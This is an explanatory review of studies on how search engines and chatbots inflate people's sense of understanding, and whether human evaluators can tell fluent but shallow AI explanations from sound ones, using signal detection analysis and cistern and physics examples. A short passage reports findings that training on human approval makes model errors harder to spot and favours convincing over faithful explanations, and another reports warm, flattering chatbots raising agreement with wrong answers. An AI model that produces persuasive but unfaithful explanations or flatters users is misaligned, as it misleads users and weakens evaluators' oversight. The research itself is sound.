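Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil studied internet search in nine experiments, published in 2015. In the basic design, some participants looked up explanations online, such as how a zip works, and others answered the same questions without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain other topics, which nobody had looked up. Those who had searched rated themselves higher.

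People who searched online for explanations of things like zips felt more able to answer questions about unrelated topics like hurricanes than people who hadn't searched, although what they read only justified more confidence about zips. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people who search start to count information they could find online as knowledge they already have. The difference remained when both groups spent the same time on the same content. Searchers also expected their brains to be more active while answering the later questions, which suggests that they were rating their own knowledge rather than what they could look up.

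Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Searching therefore seems to raise people's confidence apart from anything they learn from the text.

If two groups know the same amount about hurricanes but rate themselves differently, at least one is wrong, and the ratings alone can't show whether the more confident group overrated itself or the less confident group underrated itself. People usually lower their ratings after trying to explain something, which makes it more likely that the searchers overrated themselves.

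### Asking a chatbot

A search engine returns pages that a reader can compare, whereas a chatbot returns one finished answer. Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, tested whether asking a chatbot also inflates people's ratings, in the experiment that the preprint *Overconfidence without Understanding* reports. They used ChatGPT-4.5 to prepare explanations for four general-knowledge questions, including how zips work, and divided 102 university students at random into three groups:

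- The chatbot group put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which returned the prepared texts.
- The text group read the same texts on a screen without knowing where they came from.
- The control group had nothing to read.

The students then rated from 1 to 7 how good an explanation they could give, wrote the explanation, and rated what they had written. The chatbot group's ratings fell the most, by 0.54 points more than the text group's and 0.90 points more than the control group's. Both figures have a standard error of 0.25, so the difference from the text group could plausibly be between about 0.05 and 1.03 points. There is strong evidence that the chatbot increased the drop compared with reading nothing, but weaker evidence that it did more than the text alone.

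The chatbot group also wrote shorter explanations, which coders judged less accurate than the text group's, although both groups had received the same texts. This makes the drop in ratings harder to interpret, because the chatbot's users may have learned less without noticing. Suppose both groups first rated themselves 5, and the text group then wrote explanations worth a 4 while the chatbot group wrote explanations worth a 3.5. The chatbot group's ratings would fall further even though the chatbot had not made anyone more confident.

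The comparison also changed two things at once, because the chatbot group both asked the questions and knew that ChatGPT had supplied the answers. Adding a fourth group that read the texts, labelled as ChatGPT's, without asking anything could separate the two effects.

People can also overrate their understanding of the chatbot itself. Elsayed and Verheyen (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, asked 170 students to rate their understanding of how ChatGPT works, and the average was 4.17 out of 7. Then 80 of them explained how it works and rated themselves lower. The other 90 read a university's warning against submitting ChatGPT's text as their own. The warning did not explain how ChatGPT works, but these students rated themselves higher after reading it.

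Elsayed and Verheyen suggest that the ratings may have risen because students felt they were supposed to have learned something, or because they were rating their knowledge of what ChatGPT does instead of how it works. About 36% of the written explanations described how to use ChatGPT or what it can do, which gives the second suggestion some support. If that is the cause, reading almost anything about a subject could raise people's ratings of how well they understand it.

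Students who rated their understanding lower after explaining did not become less willing to hand in ChatGPT's text. Their willingness was already low and had little room to fall, but the result still suggests that people who lose an illusion of understanding may not behave differently.

### Feeling that one understands a system

Written explanations are hard to score, so some researchers ask people for predictions instead. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) had 40 supervised participants and 107 online workers act as lenders. A program estimated each loan applicant's risk of default, and participants tried to work out how.

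The explanations used colours and numbers to show how far each fact about an applicant moved the estimated risk above or below the average of 32%. Having three or more dependants, for example, lowered one applicant's risk by 7 percentage points. Added to the average, these contributions give the program's estimate for that applicant. But the program combines facts in ways the sum doesn't show, so the same fact may matter much more for someone else, and a reader who follows every explanation can still be wrong about the next applicant.

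Participants rated their understanding several times on a 7-point scale. A 4 meant knowing which facts matter more than others, and a 7 meant also knowing how much each value matters and how the facts interact.

| When participants rated their understanding | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing estimates without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
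| After writing their own account of the program | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the program's estimates | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many predictions were right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Online workers' ratings rose when they saw the explanations, though this may be partly because they had spent more time with the program. In the test that followed, participants answered six questions about which of five ranges an applicant's estimated risk fell into, and two about which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. Guessing would produce about 1.9 correct answers (6/5 + 2/3). Supervised participants averaged 2.85 and online workers 2.66, so they had learned something but still got most of the eight questions wrong.

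Taking the test barely changed the online workers' ratings, but learning their results left them less confident than before they had seen any explanations. Writing their own explanation of the program lowered supervised participants' ratings by 0.65 points but online workers' by only 0.14. The online workers spent less time writing, which suggests that people who explain something in a hurry may not notice the gaps in their understanding.

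Chromik and colleagues did not test a group that had seen no explanations, so their results can't show whether the explanations helped people predict the program. They do show that people can feel they understand a program fairly well and still predict it badly. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people reported understanding an AI system better and trusting it more when a language model added written explanations to charts about the system's decisions. That feeling can also mislead people about whether a model's answers are right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), the explanations that people rated most helpful left them worst at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

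### Explanations that are wrong

If readers could sense that an explanation was wrong, they should be less sure that they had understood. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, tested this with 149 trainee primary-school teachers, most of whom knew little physics. Each watched one of two videos about force, both just over two minutes long.

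One video correctly taught that a force makes an object accelerate, and that an object can keep moving at a constant speed without one. The other taught that a moving object stores force and stops when the force runs out. Both used the same narrator, the same images and the example of a golf ball rolling to a stop. The ball stops because of friction in the correct video, and because it has used up its force in the wrong one.

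When a rider stops pedalling, friction slows the bicycle down. At a constant speed, the force driving the bicycle forward cancels the friction. The wrong account is attractive because it fits everyday experience, in which the bicycle slows as if it were running out of something.

| Measure | Wrong video, before | Wrong video, after | Correct video, before | Correct video, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
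| Correct ideas about force (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Misconceptions about force (0 to 1) | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Belief of having understood (1 strongest, 5 weakest) | Not asked | 1.66 | Not asked | 1.71 |

Kulgemeyer and Wittwer compared viewers of a correct video with viewers of a wrong one. They expected the wrong video to be more convincing, but the two groups were about equally sure that they had understood, even though the wrong video nearly doubled viewers' misconceptions. Viewers therefore could not use their feeling of understanding to tell which video they had seen.

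The belief score combines self-rated understanding with opinions about the video, such as whether its examples were well chosen. Viewers may also have trusted the video because researchers were showing it to them. Nobody measured the belief beforehand, so the experiment can't show how much either video raised it.

Viewers of the correct video were also very confident, considering that their average score for correct ideas was only 0.63. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) notes that even good explanations carry this risk. It uses "illusion" only when people's belief in their understanding differs from their actual understanding, so the same strong belief can be an illusion in one viewer and accurate in another.

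Wrong answers from a chatbot can also lead people to answer questions they would otherwise have left unanswered. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants received six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

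When people weren't paid for accuracy, those without the chatbot declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment. People who could see its advice declined between 1% and 6%. They answered more questions but got fewer right (9.2% compared with 27.5%), so some of them must have abandoned answers they would otherwise have got right. The drop in "I don't know" answers was just as large when the advice appeared automatically as when people had to ask for it.

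One of the experiments also measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the chatbot and 75.9 with it. Little of this difference comes from the questions people declined, for which they presumably reported low confidence. People without the chatbot declined more often, on 17% of questions, but even if they had reported zero confidence for all of those, their confidence in the answers they gave would have averaged only about 36 (29.6/0.83).

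Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They consulted the chatbot less and did somewhat better, but still followed it too often. In one experiment, people without the chatbot got 27% of the six questions right and 32% wrong and declined to answer the rest, so they lost about 3 cents on average. People with it got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about 36 cents.

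Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible reliance on a good tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, so their confidence, though badly misplaced, wasn't necessarily unreasonable. Someone whose chatbot usually gets facts right has some reason to trust it about a turtle, and the stronger models the researchers tried often answered all but the hardest question correctly. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. The questions were also about single facts, so the results concern confidence in an answer more than a sense of understanding how something works.

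### Why easy reading can feel like understanding

People may judge how well they have understood something partly by how easy it was to take in. *Testing the Identical Effect on Predicted and Actual Memory Through Pictorial Stimuli* studied a similar error in how people predict their own memory. People tend to expect to remember pairs of identical pictures especially well, apparently because such pairs are easy to process, but they recognised them about as accurately as pairs of similar or related pictures. The evidence that ease causes the error is suggestive at best, because it comes from a complicated analysis of fairly small samples.

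The physics videos fit this idea. The correct script scored 35.6 on a standard readability formula and the wrong one scored 33.2, both of which indicate easy language, and viewers felt they had understood both equally well. But Kulgemeyer and Wittwer deliberately kept the difficulty the same, so their study can't show whether ease produces the feeling. Testing that would require presenting the same correct explanation in an easy and a difficult version, then comparing both the ratings and the test scores.

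The timing of ratings probably matters too. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, a review, reports that people predict more accurately what they will remember some time after studying than immediately afterwards. Just after reading about a zip, readers still have the sentences in mind and can easily assume they will be able to reproduce them later. Most of the studies described here collected ratings at that point.

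A satisfying explanation can also discourage people from looking further, as *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* observes about scientists. One illusion it lists is the recipient's belief that the explainer understands the subject well and has given a correct and complete account. Readers who believe this have little reason to test their own understanding.

Ease of reading is a reasonable guide to understanding, because people find a text easier to read when they know its subject well, and muddled writing often comes from a muddled writer. But the guide is useful only if easier texts tend to leave readers with a better understanding. Language models write smoothly about almost anything, whether or not they are right, so ease has become a much poorer guide.

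### When a rise in confidence is justified

A good explanation should make people more confident, because it should teach them something. AI explanations create an illusion only if they raise confidence by more than they raise understanding. To measure this, a researcher needs both quantities in the same unit, which is possible if people predict their own test scores. If *p* is the score someone predicts and *s* is the score they get, they overestimate themselves by *p* − *s*. An explanation changes that amount by

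Δ*p* − Δ*s*

Suppose a student predicts a score of 3 out of 10 and gets 3, then reads an explanation, predicts 8 and gets 6. The prediction has risen by 5 points and the score by 3, so only 3 of the 5 points are justified. In the internet search experiments, the change in score, Δ*s*, should be about zero, because looking up how zips work doesn't teach people about hurricanes.

Extra confidence can also correct an underestimate. The students in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) predicted they would get about 37% of a test right but averaged 51.2%. Greater confidence would have made their predictions more accurate even if they had learned nothing new.

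A rise in ratings is therefore neither good nor bad by itself. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), people who made mistakes and got explanations from a language-model tutor rated their learning 0.33 standard deviations higher than people who saw only the correct answer. Among those who got explanations, people whose tutor also used Socratic questioning rated their learning 0.52 standard deviations higher than the rest. Both differences could be entirely justified, because explaining and questioning are ways of teaching.

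*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared how much 85 participants thought they had learned with their test results. A standard chatbot produced high perceived understanding but the lowest tested learning. A version that gave guided hints produced the largest gains. Another version, built around what the paper calls future-self explanations, took more mental effort but brought participants' ratings of their own learning closest to their test results. The mismatch therefore depends partly on how a chatbot presents its help.

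Some studies give a more favourable picture of people's self-knowledge. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) found a correlation of 0.71 between people's ratings of their general knowledge of machine learning and their test scores. Such ratings are good for identifying who knows more, but they may all be too high, since the correlation would be the same if everyone overestimated their score by 20 points.

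Experience with AI may also make people's expectations more realistic. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, students without access to AI thought it would have raised their own test scores by 25.5 percentage points. Students with access, most of whom had used it, thought it had raised theirs by 3.0 points, close to the study's estimate of 3.9, but they thought it would raise other students' scores by 11.2 points. These beliefs are about how much AI helps, so they don't show that using AI makes people better judges of what they understand.

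People can also be right to trust an answer but wrong to think they understand it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives an example from the 1690s, when Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was most likely. His verbal explanation was faulty, and a reader who applied it to slightly different versions of the problem would have gotten wrong answers.

Whether people's confidence is justified also depends on whether they will still have the chatbot when they need the knowledge. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a study in which AI users were highly confident whether or not their answers were right, and most accepted its output with little checking. Tran (2026), in *AI-Assisted Learning and the Illusion of Competence*, compared the quality of AI-assisted coursework by 1,498 Vietnamese undergraduates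 with the knowledge they could demonstrate on their own in random checks. A student could correctly expect a high mark for the coursework but badly misjudge how they would do in the check.

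## Whether human evaluators notice a shallow explanation

A student who is too impressed by an AI explanation mostly harms their own learning. An evaluator who makes the same mistake may approve a wrong explanation that other people rely on, or help train a model to write more like it. People's overconfidence about mechanisms and models' explanation-use gaps could therefore make each other worse. The argument that they do has four steps:

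1. To tell a sound explanation of a mechanism from a shallow one, a person needs some grasp of the mechanism.
2. People overrate their grasp of mechanisms.
3. Evaluators who think they understand a mechanism see no need to check the explanation or ask an expert.
4. So when a model gives a fluent but shallow explanation, evaluators will often accept it.

The shared-illusion argument is that human evaluators miss a model's error when they share the misconception behind it. Suppose a model writes that a bicycle's chain carries the rider's effort to both wheels. An evaluator who would have drawn the chain around both wheels sees nothing wrong, and after years of cycling has no reason to look it up. Models are likely to share popular misconceptions because they learn from what people write.

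A proper test of the argument would have people judge both sound and shallow explanations of mechanisms. Few experiments do this; most have people judge answers to factual questions, which a reader can check by knowing or finding one fact.

### Judging what one could not have explained

People can often judge things they couldn't have produced. A reader who could never write a detective story may still notice that the murderer was in another city at the time of the murder. If explanations work the same way, an evaluator needs much less knowledge to catch an error in one than to write one without errors.

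Lawson's participants were almost as bad at choosing the correct picture of a bicycle as at drawing one, so the study gives little evidence that people can recognize a correct explanation they couldn't produce themselves. But unlike a picture, a written explanation can contradict itself or fail to answer the question, and a reader can notice either fault without knowing the right answer.

The closest test with explanations of mechanisms is *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein, 2023), which analysed ratings by 97 first- and second-year physics students. The students read three questions, about rolling, waves and fluids, and rated four answers to each for scientific accuracy and quality of language. For each question, the researchers had written one correct answer and ChatGPT had written the other three,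 which were all wrong, incomplete or misleading. The students thought that ChatGPT had written all four.

The hardest question was about scraps of paper at the bottom of a glass of water. When someone stirs the water and takes out the spoon, the scraps gather in the middle. The rotating water presses outwards, which raises the pressure at the edge. Friction slows the water near the bottom, so the higher pressure at the edge pushes it inwards. It then rises in the middle, moves outwards near the surface and sinks at the sides. The bottom current carries the scraps to the middle, where they stay when it fades.

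ChatGPT's three answers had different faults:

- One attributed the movement to air bubbles that lift the scraps and then escape. This could explain why the scraps rise and sink, but not why they end up in the middle.
- Another held that the paper absorbs water, becomes less dense and rises, then becomes heavier again. A reader could find this suspicious without knowing anything about stirred water.
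- The third mentioned buoyancy and a current, and put the scraps in the middle because of a "natural balancing of the currents".

Of the ChatGPT answers in the study, students rated the one about balancing currents closest to the correct answer. It has no obvious contradiction, and it mentions currents, which are the cause. But it leaves out which way the currents flow and what drives them, so nobody could use it to predict what would happen in a glass with a frictionless bottom. According to the paper's abstract, students rated this answer just as good as the correct one. In the paper's results, however, they rated the two equally for language but the correct one significantly higher for accuracy.

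Students judged accuracy much better on the rolling question, which most had seen with its solution a few weeks earlier. They rated the correct answer 4.03 out of 5 for accuracy on average, while the reported averages imply about 2.1 for the ChatGPT answers. They still gave the ChatGPT answers about 3.6 for language, so they could recognise good writing without accepting the physics.

Knowledge of physics seems to have helped evaluators tell the correct answer from the others. Before seeing any answers, students estimated how many of six points they would have earned on each question in an exam. On the rolling and wave questions, those who expected more points saw a larger difference in accuracy between the correct answer and the others. Physics staff, who rated the answers in a pilot study, saw a still larger difference, though there were only three to ten of them per question. One staff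 member rejected the correct answer about the paper scraps, then explained that they had rushed and had probably misread the question.

These conditions probably made the task easier than ordinary evaluation. Every set included a correct answer, so students could compare the other answers with it and see what they lacked. Most students had also said beforehand that AI answers can contain errors. In Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's experiment with physics videos, trainee teachers who knew little physics each saw only one explanation. Those who saw the wrong explanation were as sure as the other viewers that they had understood.

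How much readers need to know to judge an explanation depends on the flaw. They can catch a contradiction or a missing step with little knowledge of the subject. They need more to catch an explanation that is coherent but wrong, or one that gives a vague phrase instead of a cause.

### Whether evaluators know the limits of their knowledge

Research on the illusion of explanatory depth is good evidence that people overrate their understanding of zips and bicycles, but it doesn't show that they feel competent to judge every explanation they read. The students in Dahlkemper and colleagues' study expected to score the fewest points on the question about the paper scraps, and they were also worst at judging explanations for that question. They never solved the problems, so their estimates could still have been too high, but they ranked the questions correctly by difficulty.

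On that question, however, students who expected more points were no better at telling the correct answer from the faulty ones. The topic was new to most of them, so their estimates may have reflected general confidence more than knowledge of fluids.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that familiarity can be an even worse guide. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot, which gave the right answer to three and a wrong answer to the other three. One question asked which South American country has the highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The right answer is Colombia, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela. Because the questions are factual, they test whether people accept a false statement but not whether they accept a shallow explanation.

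When the chatbot was wrong, people who felt more familiar with the topic were more likely to agree with it, with the odds rising by about 52% for each standard deviation of familiarity. But people who were more confident in their own answer were less likely to have been misled. Confidence in a particular answer may therefore help indicate whether someone has been misled, even when feeling familiar with the topic doesn't.

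The link with familiarity may be weaker support for the shared-illusion argument than it appears, because causation could run the other way. Participants rated their familiarity after reading the chatbot's answer and choosing their own, so someone who had just accepted a plausible paragraph about Venezuela might have felt that they had known it all along.

### Whether evaluators look things up

An evaluator who can't judge an explanation may still be able to find someone who can. For example, a search for why tea leaves gather in the middle of a stirred cup quickly turns up the correct explanation, which also applies to the paper scraps. Evaluators' lack of knowledge would matter much less if they searched whenever they needed to.

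Yazan and colleagues gave participants a web search button and recorded which pages they opened. 82 people consulted sources other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 never did. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, so most of them checked from habit.

Whether people checked depended far more on their trust in chatbots than on how familiar they felt with the topic. People who felt familiar with it were slightly less likely to check, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. The data therefore point to a different cause from the one in the shared-illusion argument, which is that people think they already know. Someone with no illusions about their own knowledge may still skip the search because they think the chatbot knows.

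Checking ordinary websites had almost no relationship with accuracy, whereas people who consulted another AI tool were somewhat more accurate. This is partly because Yazan and colleagues wanted questions that chatbots get wrong. They found them mostly where online sources conflict or where a source meets only some of the conditions in the question, so people searching the web met the same misleading pages.

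Yazan and colleagues also cite work by Aslett and colleagues, in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate a false or misleading news article as true. In another study they cite, by Kim and colleagues, people answered medical questions, some with a chatbot's help. Those who searched the web agreed less blindly with the chatbot and got more answers right, but overall, people with the chatbot did worse than people without it.

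Searching for a mechanism could be easier or harder than this. Many textbooks explain how a zip works, and they mostly agree. But a reader who finds a correct account still has to compare it with the model's. The same mechanism can be described in different words, and accounts of different mechanisms can share terms. A reader who knows that the right explanation of the paper scraps involves a current might wrongly accept the answer about balancing currents.

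### Length, wording and fluency

Evaluators who can't judge an explanation's content may rely on features such as its length and how sure it sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* with 301 people, who read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated how likely the answer was to be right. Two groups of questions came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and a third from a trivia collection.

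Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people separated right answers from wrong ones. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. People who read the models' usual explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

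In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how confident they sounded. Some began with "I am sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The long versions had a median of between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words. People trusted the explanations more when they sounded sure and when they were long. But the long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong, with an AUC of 0.54 compared with 0.57 for the shortest versions.

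This result is less surprising given how little the participants knew about the multiple-choice subjects. They followed the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. An expert reading the same explanations might have gained much more from them.

The experiment also scored only the answers. One question asked what two carts have in common just after one runs into the other and sticks to it. The correct choice is velocity, because they now move together. One short explanation, in its confident version, chose velocity on the grounds that velocity "is conserved in collisions". That is false. Momentum is conserved, so a 1.5 kg cart that hits a stationary 0.5 kg cart slows to three quarters of its speed:

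1.5*v* = (1.5 + 0.5)*v*′, so *v*′ = 0.75*v*

An experiment that scores only answers would have counted anyone who trusted this explanation as a good judge, because the answer was right. But someone who learned from the explanation would have got the next collision wrong. Such experiments can therefore miss the kind of error that matters for mechanistic understanding.

Confident wording can also reduce trust. Aalborg University describes an experiment in which 24 people generally found confident answers more credible, but some lost trust when the chatbot was too assertive, especially if it couldn't support its answer. The sample is too small to show how common each reaction is.

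Style can influence evaluators even when they score answers against separate criteria. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators scored several models' answers over three rounds on criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. They often confused the criteria with one another. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed but wrong answers as credible. The study was small and partly interpretive, so it is better evidence of how evaluators go wrong than of how often.

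In the physics study too, answers rated higher for language were generally rated higher for accuracy, with a correlation between 0.45 and 0.60. When Dahlkemper and colleagues corrected for perceived language quality, the differences in perceived accuracy between the answers shrank, most of all for the question about waves. They concluded that language strongly influences judgements of accuracy. But the language score included how comprehensible an answer was, and a student who spots a mistake may find the answer harder to follow, so the correlation doesn't establish which judgement influenced the other.

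To find out whether fluency makes errors harder to notice, an experiment would have to vary fluency and errors separately, by giving readers fluent and clumsy versions of both right and wrong answers. If fluency raised ratings of right and wrong answers equally, it would be making readers more generous. If it raised ratings of wrong answers more, it would also be making errors harder to notice. Testing readers' knowledge of the subject beforehand would help show whether fluency misleads only people who know too little to catch the errors.

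### Poorer discrimination or greater leniency

Signal detection theory distinguishes the two ways fluency could lead evaluators to accept more unsound explanations. It assumes that each explanation gives the evaluator some impression of soundness, and that the evaluator accepts the explanation if that impression exceeds a threshold. Sound explanations make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap, so wherever the threshold is set, the evaluator will accept some unsound explanations or reject some sound ones.

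Let H be the share of sound explanations that an evaluator accepts and F the share of unsound ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. The sensitivity d′ measures the distance between the two groups of impressions, and so how well the evaluator can tell them apart. The criterion c measures how strict the threshold is. A negative value means the evaluator leans towards accepting.

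The next table compares three invented evaluators.

| Invented evaluator | Sound accepted | Unsound accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading plain explanations | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| More lenient | 95% | 75% | 0.97 | −1.16 |
| Worse at discriminating | 85% | 70% | 0.51 | −0.78 |

Suppose the first evaluator starts reading more fluent explanations and becomes the lenient one. The share of unsound explanations that pass rises from 60% to 75%, but d′ hardly changes. The evaluator accepts more explanations of both kinds and can still tell sound from unsound almost as well as before. The third evaluator also passes more unsound explanations than the first, but because of losing about half the ability to tell the two apart.

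The difference between being lenient and being unable to recognize a shallow explanation matters because the two problems have different causes. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that in experiments on people, changing the rewards for right and wrong responses shifts their criterion but not their ability to discriminate. An evaluator who is merely lenient might therefore become stricter if passing bad work were penalized more heavily. Strictness alone wouldn't help an evaluator who can't tell shallow explanations from sound ones, because they would also reject sound ones.

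In Steyvers and colleagues' results, longer explanations seem to make people more lenient. They raised people's confidence without clearly changing their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which was already poor. If impressions follow bell curves with equal spread, d′ is √2 times z(AUC). People's AUC of 0.59 then corresponds to a d′ of about 0.32, compared with about 0.95 for the models' internal probabilities, which had an AUC of 0.75. So for people who know little about a subject, weak discrimination is the larger problem, and longer explanations add leniency.

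In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, half the participants had a warm chatbot, which used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!" Warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants agreed with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the result for wrong answers, which was the only one of the two that was statistically significant. The odds of agreement also rose with familiarity with the topic, by about 42% for right answers and 52% for wrong ones. Warmth and familiarity both seem to increase agreement in general more than they hide particular errors.

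Leniency has less effect when evaluators compare two answers, as they typically do to produce training data for a reward model. An evaluator who is equally generous to both still has to choose one. The chance of choosing a right answer over a wrong one equals the AUC, so people like those in Steyvers and colleagues' study would choose the right one about 59% of the time. They may do better when both answers are to the same question, because the differences stand out.

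Style matters more in comparisons if only one answer has it. Let *b* be the advantage that greater length or fluency gives to the wrong answer, in the same units as d′. The chance of choosing the right answer is then

Φ((d′ − *b*)/√2)

where Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. With a d′ of 0.32 and no advantage, the result is 59%. If the wrong answer has an advantage of 0.32, the choice is no better than a coin toss, and with a larger advantage the evaluator will usually choose the wrong answer. An expert with a d′ of 2 would still choose correctly 88% of the time with the same disadvantage.

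Agarwal and colleagues argue that current training favours explanations that people find convincing over ones that accurately describe the model's reasoning. Researchers have also found that training a model on human approval can make its errors harder for evaluators to spot.

### Teachers who check AI feedback

Teachers know their subject and check other people's explanations as part of their job, so they should be among the better evaluators. The number of errors they need to catch depends on how often the model is wrong. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a language model gave 70 students feedback on a mock statistics exam after instructors had supplied the correct answers. Of 2,389 pieces of feedback, 167 (6.99%) contained errors.

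When errors are that rare, leniency can be reasonable. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 pieces of feedback, 70 of them wrong, and accepts sound and wrong pieces at the same rates as the first invented evaluator. The teacher rejects 28 wrong pieces and 93 sound ones, so more than three quarters of the rejections are unnecessary. A teacher who behaves like the lenient evaluator accepts about 10 more wrong pieces but rejects about 46 fewer sound ones. Many teachers with a lot of marking would accept that exchange, though students who receive the extra errors might not.

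Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, studied how teachers handled 1,349 AI-generated drafts of feedback on short answers, mainly in chemistry and computer science. The 117 teachers accepted 77.8% of the drafts unchanged, and 57 of them never edited one. When teachers edited a draft, they mostly shortened it, from an average of 48 words to 41, and kept most of the meaning.

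Borchers and colleagues measured editing but did not record which drafts were wrong, so we can't conclude from the unchanged drafts that the teachers weren't checking. If only 7% of drafts contained errors, a teacher who corrected every one of them and changed nothing else would still have passed on 93% unchanged. Some edits did correct the model's judgement, as when a teacher replaced congratulations with a comment that the student's answer was generic and incomplete. We can't tell from the data how many such corrections the teachers missed.

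Trainee teachers often misjudged who wrote feedback because they went by its length, but length had less influence on how they used it. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), 273 trainees each received one message about how to improve a learning goal in mathematics, written by an expert, a fellow trainee or a language model. They identified the source correctly in 36% to 46% of cases, compared with about 33% expected by chance, and their guesses followed the length of the message. They also rated the model's feedback more highly when they thought a person had written it. But how much of the advice they used depended on its quality, which was coded independently. People's stated judgements may therefore make them look easier to mislead than they are, at least when they have to apply the advice. The experiment didn't test whether trainees could find errors in the teaching advice.

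In *Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content* (2024), trainee physics teachers noticed vague terms, incorrect content and superficial lesson plans when they assessed teaching materials on acoustics for clarity, correctness, appropriateness and precision. They still considered ChatGPT helpful, mainly because it answers quickly. These opinions are compatible, since a fast draft can be worth correcting, but a good impression of earlier answers may make people less critical of the next one.

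Some errors are hard to notice even for someone who knows the subject. Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une explication*, discuss feedback on language learning. A learner who writes "Yesterday I go to the shop" may not know the past form of the verb, or may know it but misunderstand when to use it. An AI tutor that explains the form corrects the sentence accurately but may misidentify the cause of the mistake. Knight and colleagues argue that learners, and often teachers, find such failures difficult to detect, though they don't measure how often teachers miss them. To judge the explanation in this example, a teacher has to know something about the learner as well as English.

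Some teachers know these limits well. In interviews for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), one warned that AI can give incorrect content a polished structure, and that a teacher without a grounding in the subject would pass it on. Another twice failed to teach a topic with AI support, succeeded only after returning to the textbook, and now reads the textbook first and uses AI once the topic is clear. A third used AI to generate a twelve-question test and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook.

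These teachers are counterexamples to the claim that evaluators overrate their knowledge and so never seek help. They learned caution partly from their mistakes, which a failed lesson or a mismatched test soon reveals. An online rater who compares two explanations of a zip usually gets no such correction. A teacher with a textbook can also check the model's output against it, although this still takes subject knowledge.

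## Procedures that test understanding instead of fluency

An evaluator who can't tell from reading an explanation whether it is sound may still be able to test it. A toilet cistern makes a good example. In a common design, a hollow float at the end of an arm rests on the water. Flushing empties the cistern, so the float drops and the arm opens the inlet valve. The incoming water then lifts the float until the arm presses the valve shut.

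Suppose a model explains instead that the float follows the water level while the growing weight of the water presses the inlet valve closed. This explanation is false, because the float closes the valve. But it includes the right parts in the right order, and the water does stop when the cistern is full, so a hurried evaluator could easily accept it.

### Predicting the model's other answers

An evaluator can use an explanation to predict how the model will answer a changed question, then ask the model and compare. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "counterfactual simulatability" for how well an explanation supports such predictions. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, the evaluator would predict that it will also say penguins can fly.

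For the cistern, the evaluator could ask what happens if the float has a hole and fills with water. According to the weight account, the water should stop as usual. If the model answers that the water keeps running, its account is a poor guide to its other answers. If it answers that the water stops, the account has correctly predicted the model's answer, but both are wrong. The procedure tests whether an explanation reliably predicts the model's answers, even if it is wrong about cisterns.

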